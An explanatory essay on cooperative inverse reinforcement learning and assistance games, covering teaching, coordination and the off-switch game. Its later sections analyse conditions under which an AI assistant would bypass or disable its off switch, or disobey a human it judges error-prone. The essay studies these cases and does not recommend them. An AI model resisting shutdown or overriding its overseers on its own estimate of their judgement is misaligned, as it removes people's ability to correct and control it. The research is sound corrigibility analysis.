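# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning as an Agent Design and as a Tool of Analysis

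## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine assistant who share a task. Both are scored by the person's preferences, but only the person knows them at the start, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an autonomous system pursue what the people around it value.

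"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with afterwards had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Specifying the right purpose is hard. For example, if designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. CIRL drops the step of writing the purpose down. The assistant instead has the fixed aim of earning reward for the human, a set of hypotheses about what the human finds rewarding, and a way of learning which one is right.

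### Rewards, decisions and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. The usual model of an agent that collects reward over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

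An agent in an MDP sees the whole state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it sees only part. A POMDP agent therefore has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part.

Bayes' rule specifies how a belief should change with evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to want coffee or tea. It assumes that coffee drinkers walk to the coffee machine on nine mornings in ten, and that tea drinkers do so on three in ten, perhaps to fetch a cup for somebody else. One walk to the machine raises the probability of coffee from 50% to 75%, because coffee drinkers are three times as likely to make that walk. A second walk raises it to 90%. In general, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that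 they add up to one. The starting probabilities are called the prior. The assumption about how coffee and tea drinkers behave is called the human model, and the assistant needs one to infer anything about what the person wants from a walk to the machine.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, tries to infer the reward function that observed behaviour serves, whereas planning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. IRL requires an assumption about how good the behaviour is. Early algorithms assumed it was optimal, but many reward functions still fitted equally well, so the algorithms needed another rule to pick one. Later algorithms assumed a noisily rational human, who chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

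Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes the success of IRL with model helicopters. The algorithm inferred what an expert pilot was trying to do, instead of copying the controls, and then flew the stunts better than the pilot had. Lawrence Chan, who was an intern in the Berkeley group in 2017, recalls a more ambitious plan in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The plan was to use IRL to infer human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise those values. Chan calls this a very naive sketch and says people knew that at the time.

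Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan. One is that the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. If it infers from a person's morning routine that they want coffee, it will want coffee for itself, which is not what anyone intended. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described the result as a robot that washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee. The fix is to give the robot a fixed objective of maximising reward *for the human*, so that it learns only what that reward consists of. Such a robot watches the morning routine and has the person's coffee ready the next day.

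The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the human does the task as though no robot were there, and efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee never shows where the spare coffee is, or what happens to a pot left on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and point these things out, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol or try making a cup itself, even if the first one was bad. Russell's book gives the similar example of a surgeon who slows down when a trainee is present to point out mistakes to avoid and plans for an emergency. A surgeon operating alone would have no reason to do this, so an IRL algorithm would misread it. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that under IRL a person cannot use language to describe a goal, and can only show the system how to talk.

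### The game

CIRL repairs both flaws by putting the human and the assistant into one game with one reward. The 2016 paper calls the assistant a robot, hence the letters H and R. The game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the players choose aᴴ and aᴿ.
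- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One member of the set, θ, fixes what the human wants, and it stays the same for the whole game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function, which gives both players the same number at each step.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters. Both players know it, and it supplies the assistant's prior.
- γ, the discount factor.

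The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose an action. They then both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), each sees the other's action, and the world moves to its next state according to T. In the 2016 definition the players act simultaneously, though in many later versions they take turns.

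The human's policy πᴴ may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The assistant's policy πᴿ may depend only on the past states and actions. Rewards are missing from that list, and this is easy to overlook: the assistant earns reward at each step but cannot consult the score. If it could, it might read θ off the numbers and would have much less need to watch the human. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises the expected value of

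Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ),

averaged over the possible values of θ as well as over chance events in the world.

The assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, as in the coffee machine example, but the probability of a human action given θ now comes from the human's policy, which the human may choose with the assistant's inference in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of such games that the change in belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the observed action. In its running example, a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. At most of the points that matter, a block can go to the side or on top. A block on top favours one shape over the other only if people with different targets would place it differently, so the robot has to estimate what the person would have done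 with the other target.

In CIRL, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn because they share a reward, even though the reward function has no term for either activity. If a slow, instructive demonstration lowers the human's reward by two units this morning but makes the assistant's coffee half a unit better on each of the next ten mornings, a person who counted only this morning's reward would skip it. But the human's total in CIRL includes everything the assistant does later, so the demonstration gains three units overall, or about 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The assistant's total also depends on serving the right θ, so it is worth giving up a little reward for information that might change what the assistant does next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is the stated objective rather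 than a by-product of maximizing the shared reward.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also compares the game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer looks for incentives that will make an employee act in the employer's interest. Unlike an employee, the assistant in CIRL has no desires of its own and differs from the human only in what it does not know. This is a strong idealisation, because the definition assumes a machine whose objective is the human's reward and does not explain how to build one.

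### From hidden goals to assistance games

Much of this structure existed before 2016. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that watches a person work and picks helpful actions, with the person's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the model a "hidden-goal MDP", and the journal version of the first paper (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) set it out at length. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to find, and then the person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the person takes, but never the goal, and all rewards are measured from the person's point of view.

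The assistants in the 2014 article substantially reduced the effort of human subjects in two game-like environments and of users moving through folders on a desktop computer. However, finding the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Fern and colleagues therefore turned to short-sighted rules. For a restricted version of the problem, where unhelpful actions by the assistant do no harm, they proved that such a rule does worse than an assistant that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal was at the start.

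The hidden goal, the common objective and the inference from behaviour all predate CIRL, which changed the human's role. In the formal definition of a hidden-goal MDP, the person's policy π is given, alongside the states and the transition probabilities. The policy may be a poor one, and the assistant may have to estimate it from data, but it is a fixed part of the environment. The person reacts to the state of the world, which the assistant may have altered, but never to what the assistant believes. The CIRL definition lists only the human's available actions and lets the human choose the policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the hidden-goal model as a special case of their own and call this difference crucial, since a person whose policy is fixed in advance cannot adapt it to teach the assistant. The drawback is that the designer can no longer take the human's behaviour as given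 and solve for the assistant's policy alone.

Russell then brought the idea to a wider public in *Human Compatible*. He argues that AI research has long used a mistaken standard, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve *its* objectives. He proposes instead to build machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and offers three principles for doing so: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell (2017) had already put the first principle on a conference slide, within a year or so of the CIRL paper.

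Rohin Shah, then a researcher in the Berkeley group, noted in a summary of the book that each principle has a counterpart in the game. The first corresponds to the shared reward function. Because the human and the robot are both part of the modelled world, this function can reward a state in which the human drinks coffee without rewarding one in which the robot does. The second, uncertainty, arises because only the human sees θ, so the robot must maintain a belief about it. The third corresponds to how the robot makes inferences. It assumes that the human picks the actions that best serve the reward, given that the robot does not yet know it.

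In the book, Russell calls any such situation an "assistance game" because the robot is by definition supposed to help the human. He mentions in an endnote that the original term was "CIRL game". The new name suits the model better, because inverse reinforcement learning ends with an estimate of somebody's reward function, whereas solving the game means finding a policy that helps, and an assistant can often help well with a rough estimate.

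The new name also covers more. Shah treats the two terms as old and new names for the same thing, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is the simplest base case and assistance games are the larger class. His doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), uses the terms the same way. The larger class can include several humans, people who are still learning their own preferences, and worlds that neither player can fully observe. By 2025 the broad name was standard. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Russell and Dragan, presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a reward model on people's judgements and then optimising an AI system against it.

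### Two readings and what each must deliver

Much of the later debate about these games concerns corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct because, as Russell put it in his 2017 slides, it is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". CIRL has no off switch or rule of obedience. A human's command to stop is one more action in Aᴴ, and it affects the assistant's choices as evidence about θ. Any corrigibility therefore has to come from the assistant's uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game*, a follow-up paper by the same four researchers, gave conditions under which it does.

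The 2016 paper ends by proposing that the model be used to design algorithms for robots that interact with people, and to analyse the incentives of both parties when a machine learns a reward. The framework can therefore be read as an agent design or as a tool of analysis, and the same evidence can count heavily against one reading and hardly at all against the other.

As an *agent design*, CIRL specifies a system that someone should build. The system would hold a belief over θ, update it as people act, and choose the actions with the highest expected reward under that belief. This requires algorithms that work on tasks of realistic size, with far more possible preferences than coffee and tea. The prior has to give some probability to what people actually want, and the human model has to be close enough to real behaviour that evidence moves the belief in the right direction. The finished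 system also has to actually pursue the human's reward, which the theory only assumes. If corrigibility is the reason for building the system, it must still accept correction when its designers have got some of this wrong, since that is when correction matters most.

As a tool of analysis, CIRL is a model for stating problems and deriving incentives, whether or not anyone ever builds the ideal assistant. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the typical exercise is to suppose that the person plays one strategy and the robot another, make some assumptions about the environment and the possible goals, and work out how well the pair does. An unrealistic human or an unworkable algorithm is not in itself an objection to this use, just as a frictionless plane is not an objection in mechanics. But the results have to apply to systems that people do build, such as those trained by RLHF, and reveal failures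 or remedies that would have been hard to see without CIRL. They also have to hold when the idealisations are relaxed, and do more than restate them.

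## How would an ideal human and assistant behave in such a game?

The ideal human and assistant follow the best pair of policies for the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) note that this pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, which represents what the human wants. This would include agreeing on what every action would mean. People and machines can rarely coordinate like this in advance, so the researchers warn that finding the best pair is not the same as solving the game. The best pair is still worth working out, because no real pair can do better and because it explains when a person should teach.

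### One planner for two players

A problem in which several agents each see only part of the situation is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, and planning for it is much harder than planning for one agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private hint that is right 80% of the time, and they lose points if they choose different doors. A rescuer therefore has to estimate where the victim is, what hint their partner got, and what their partner is guessing about them. The number of possible plans also grows rapidly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible hints per step, two agents have 16,384 joint plans for three steps and more than a billion for four.

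Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents planning over a limited number of steps. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A POMDP with one agent is PSPACE-complete, like the hidden-goal problem of Fern and colleagues, and complexity theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are easier than NEXP-complete ones.

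CIRL avoids most of the difficulty because θ is the only private information and never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore borrow a construction from control theory, in which an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Since the human's right action depends on θ, the coordinator gives the human a rule for choosing an action based on θ.

In a cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). On each turn, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The coordinator might tell the robot to prepare meat, and tell the human, who knows which dish they want, to prepare tomatoes if they want soup, or bread if they want a sandwich.

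The coordinator is a single agent, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For example, a kitchen with 100 possible states and two recipes has 200 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had observed so far, so it would grow with every step.

The coordinator can achieve exactly what the two players can. Since the robot has no private information, the coordinator can copy any policy the robot might follow, and it can express any human policy as a series of rules. Conversely, each player can work out the coordinator's instructions and carry out its own part. The coordinator's best plan is therefore also the best pair of policies for the game.

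A POMDP agent needs only its current belief to act optimally, and the coordinator's belief is the same as the robot's belief about θ. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those two things and θ. For example, once the robot has updated its belief, it doesn't need to remember whether the human reached for the tomatoes on the first turn or the third. The human has seen everything the robot has seen, so they can track its belief too and use it to decide whether another hint is worth giving.

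The reduction gives the coordinator far more actions to choose from. It has to pick an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human's action for every possible θ, so it has |Aᴿ|·|Aᴴ|^|Θ| combinations to choose from. In the cooking game that is 4 × 4², or 64. With ten recipes it would be over four million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so the reduction alone can solve only very small games. Their own algorithm searches far fewer combinations. They also note that the robot's half of the solution is optimal only if the human always picks the best action.

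### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates ideal human behavior with a game small enough to solve by hand. A person wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on paperclips. A bundle of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every θ equally likely.

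The game is easiest to analyze starting with the robot's turn, when no more evidence can arrive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should then act as though θ were equal to the mean of its belief. The value of a bundle is linear in θ, so its expected value depends only on that mean. If the robot has concluded that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, the mean is 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed bundle and 15 for the paperclips.

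The spread of the belief does matter while the robot can still learn. Suppose a robot knows θ is either 0 or 1 and thinks both equally likely. The mean of its belief is 0.5, so if it has to act now, it makes 50 of each item and earns 50. If it could ask first, it would make 90 of the right item and earn 90, so asking is worth 40. A robot certain that θ is 0.5 also makes 50 of each, but it would gain nothing by asking.

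Suppose the person ignores the robot and makes the bundle they like best. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An IRL robot assumes the person behaves this way. When it sees two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips when it sees two paperclips. When it sees one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

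A person with θ = 0.49 is almost indifferent between the two products but likes staples very slightly more. Their options are:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The greedy choice is two staples. By giving up 0.02 on their own turn, the person can gain 4.1 on the robot's.

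The same calculation works for any θ. Counting both turns, the person is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The mixed option is at least as good as the staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as the paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554, while the greedy person does so only at a single value of θ.

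Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if alone, but that when the robot uses IRL, the human can do better by acting differently. A person who understands the robot will therefore depart from the behavior it assumes, to help it learn. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach the robot quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward.

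In this game, the broken assumption does not lead the robot to make the wrong bundle. An IRL robot that sees one of each wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but its choice of bundle is still right. A robot that knew the person was teaching would respond to each demonstration in the same way, so the person's and the robot's policies are best responses to each other. The average gain from teaching is small. With θ drawn uniformly, a greedy person and the robot together earn 69. Teaching adds about 0.27, and telling the robot θ outright would add only about 0.28. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it doesn't show how much teaching usually helps.

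In the paper's published NIPS (2016) reviews, one referee asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot could make only the same three bundles as the person, the person would want it to make their own favourite, and the greedy demonstration would show the robot exactly what to make. Teaching helps when the best action in the human's own task does not reveal a difference that matters in the robot's. That can also happen when both have the same abilities, if the robot will face situations that the demonstration did not cover.

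### Teaching a robot to cross a grid

The experiment in the 2016 paper is a game of this kind. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot learns from the human's moves, and then the robot takes over. The reward at each point depends on the point's distance from 3 or 10 known locations. θ gives each location a weight between −1 and 1, so being near a location can raise or lower the reward. The thesis adds that the robot starts its half from a random position, so it needs to know about more of the map than the human's favourite spot.

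The robot learned by a standard IRL method, and the experiment compared two kinds of human. The expert collected as much reward as possible, which usually meant heading for the best spot and staying there. The instructive human looked for a path that earned reward and also gave the robot the right impression. Features here are measures of how close a path stays to each location. The instructive human worked out the average features, φ_θ, that the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and then chose the path τ that maximised

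φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises features that differ from the ones the robot would expect, and η sets its weight. This only approximates the human's best response, but it produces recognisable teaching. In one example with two good areas, the instructive human visited both, whereas the expert went straight to the better one and the robot learned little else.

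Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both humans on the same 500 random reward parameters in each condition. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. They also measured how far the paths implied by the estimate diverged from those implied by the true θ, and the squared error of the estimate itself. Lower is better on all three:

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
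|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, teaching removed nearly all the regret. With ten, it cut regret by almost three quarters, even though the robot's estimate of θ hardly improved. The robot was still wrong about many of the weights, but presumably less often about the ones that affected where it should go.

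Hadfield-Menell also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects nearly random behaviour learns almost nothing from the human's path. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same path for many different values of θ, so the human can't show it which of those values is right. At an intermediate setting, the robot considers a small detour unusual but possible, so the human can use one to convey information about θ.

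All the humans in this experiment were simulated. The instructive one knew the true θ as a list of numbers, knew which algorithm the robot was running, and could compute what that algorithm would expect. A person with a joystick would know much less. One of the NIPS referees complained that there was no experiment with real data, and another asked whether the expert did badly only because it gave a single demonstration. The second concern seems fair, since several expert paths from different starting points might have given the robot much of the same information as the instructive demonstration.

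### When the players have not agreed on a code

The simulated teacher had to adapt to a robot whose method was fixed and known. In the full game both players adapt, and each needs to know what the other's actions mean. The robot also needs to know the human's policy to update its belief. The coordinator dictates that policy, but without a coordinator the robot has to guess it.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which the human and robot fail to coordinate. The human demonstrates a task on a map where two routes are equally good. The robot must later choose between a place with lava and a place without. The human is equally likely to like or dislike lava, but this preference doesn't affect the demonstration task. If the human picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about the preference and has to guess. Neither player can improve on this equilibrium alone, even though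 a better one exists, because the human gains nothing by choosing a route carefully if the robot ignores the choice, and the robot can't learn anything from a random choice.

They would do better with a code in which one route means lava is good and the other means it is bad. The reverse code would work equally well, but if the human uses one code and the robot the other, the robot will get the lava wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. The cooking game has a milder version of this problem. In one of its optimal solutions, the human signals that they want a sandwich by doing nothing on the first turn. A robot that did not know the plan might conclude that the human was slow.

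Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players could arrive at a good pair of policies, a problem they call equilibrium acquisition. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note from a workshop on specifying preferences, gives conditions under which the players converge to an approximate equilibrium. The note describes these conditions as "arguably very strong" and leaves open how to ensure that the equilibrium is a good one.

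A designer who does not know whether people will teach a robot has to choose which to assume, and either assumption could be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a literal robot, which assumes that the human is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the human is teaching a literal robot. They proved that a literal robot with a teaching human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a human who is not teaching. A human who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who just does the task, by the definition of teaching. The literal robot is also by definition the best response to a human who is just doing the task, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with that human and may do worse.

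They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 real people recruited online for an earlier study. The participants walked across a grid to a goal, and stepping on tiles of some colours lost them points. Some were also told that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive a bonus for the learner's score. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers, but with real people the literal robot was better at working out which colours were dangerous. This was true even when people were trying to teach, although in that case the difference was not statistically significant.

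Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. These results support half of the 2016 prediction. Most people changed their behaviour when they knew somebody was learning from it, but a robot that assumed a particular style of teaching gained nothing from the assumption.

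Simulations in Hadfield-Menell's thesis also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the human's side. In a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, averaged over robots trained with different human models. When the human acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with a noisy one. Helping people teach may therefore be more useful than building robots that expect expert lessons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that their coordinated solutions could help train better teachers. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, cautions that in complicated robotics tasks people may find optimal teaching harder than doing the task well, because they have to think about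 how the robot learns as well as the task.

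## Why would an assistant unsure of its goal accept being switched off?

In the games described so far, people taught robots what to make or where to go. A person who reaches for a robot's off switch also gives it information, because they presumably expect its plan to do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether this information gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch. A robot with a fixed objective usually has no such reason.

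### Act, wait or switch off

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. U is negative if the action would do harm. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, either because it is unsure what the human wants or because it lacks some fact that the human has. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, it can propose the action and wait for an answer, or it can switch itself off. As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same payoff:

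| The robot | The human presses the switch | The human doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, because an action that the human blocks counts as zero. A robot that doesn't wait will act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so its best alternative is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference:

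Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least zero and blocks it otherwise. Compared with acting at once, waiting for this human replaces every harmful outcome with zero and leaves the good ones alone. Compared with switching off, it keeps every good outcome and adds no bad ones. The incentive is the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min(E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0)).

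Neither term can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both terms are above zero and waiting is strictly the best choice, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. A rational human would allow the action in the good case and block it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 4.

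The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on U. If a random power cut stopped the robot half the time, waiting to see whether it happened would be worth half of 4, or 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore insist on modelling the human as someone who chooses, because a robot that treated the human as a random part of its environment would never strictly prefer to wait.

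### Deference and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds a version of it in notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. According to the theorem, a person who can look at free evidence before making a decision never expects to do worse by looking, and expects to do better if the evidence might change the decision. This is because someone who looks first can pick a different act for each possible result, and can still pick the act they would have chosen without looking. In the example above, the evidence is the human's answer, which reveals whether U is positive.

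The theorem requires that the evidence be free and that gathering it not change the options. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. The decision maker must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

The likeness is imperfect even when these conditions hold. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that a robot that defers to a human learns from the answer but also gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". This makes no difference with a rational human, because the robot would never want to use that option, but it does when the human can be wrong.

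### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human in the worked example errs at rate e, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one with that probability. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6.8, well above the 4 from acting at once. The two are equal when e is one third, and above that the robot does better by acting without asking the human. At 40%, for example, waiting is worth only 3.2. At that rate, a robot that could hear the human's answer and then decide for itself would get 4, because the action would still be worth about 1.8 on average after a "no", so it would act whatever the answer was. Hearing the answer can't lower the robot's expected payoff, so the loss from waiting comes from having to obey it.

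*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of waiting for the human's decision, given any belief the assistant holds about the action and any pattern of human error. This value depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting at once when the harm the human is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit the human is expected to block.

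The robot in the worked example therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious human than a careless one. If the human carelessly approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by asking. If the human catches every bad action but also blocks 60% of good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2.

A confident robot also tolerates fewer mistakes by its user. Neth uses an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant considers booking a hotel that could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18, so asking is better as long as the user errs less than about 31% of the time. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the assistant will book without asking if the user errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

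If the robot is certain of U and believes the action is worth 4, it expects 4 from acting and 4(1 − e) from waiting, so any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to disable the switch. The robot in the worked example also expected 4 from acting, but it was uncertain of U and was willing to wait for a human who was wrong almost a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then it gains nothing by waiting, because it expects the human to do what it would have done.

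### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means the human switches it off. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction means the human lets it act. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random, regardless of whether the action was good.

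In the other term, π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when the action gets slightly better. If the slope is zero on average, the human's answers don't track U usefully and the robot gains nothing from them. The term also grows with σ², because good answers are worth more to a robot that is more uncertain. The formula comes from subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative from E[Uπ(U)], which equals μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)] when U is Gaussian.

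For a noisily rational human, the paper uses

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy the human is. As β approaches zero, the human becomes rational. When it is very large, the answer is close to a coin flip. The average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β, which is small if the human is very noisy. It is also small if the human nearly always gives the same answer.

The paper's example is an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the car's belief about the value of driving on has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the toddler has a β of 20. The toddler would let a trip worth 10 continue only about 62% of the time. The first term of the formula is about 0.01 and the second about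 3.8, so the car should ignore the toddler. If the passenger is a rational adult and the standard deviation is 20, the terms are about 7.0 and 3.1, so the car should wait.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends this kind of disobedience. It proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person giving the orders is rational. If the person isn't, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident.

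This is sensible for a car that can tell the owner from the child. However, the off switch then depends on the robot's estimate of the human's judgement. A more capable robot could use the same calculation to ignore an adult it considered badly informed, and it might be wrong about that.

### Why designers can't simply add uncertainty

More uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, so a designer might want to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a model where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how preferences vary across customers, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what this customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by telling it that the signal is noisier than it is.

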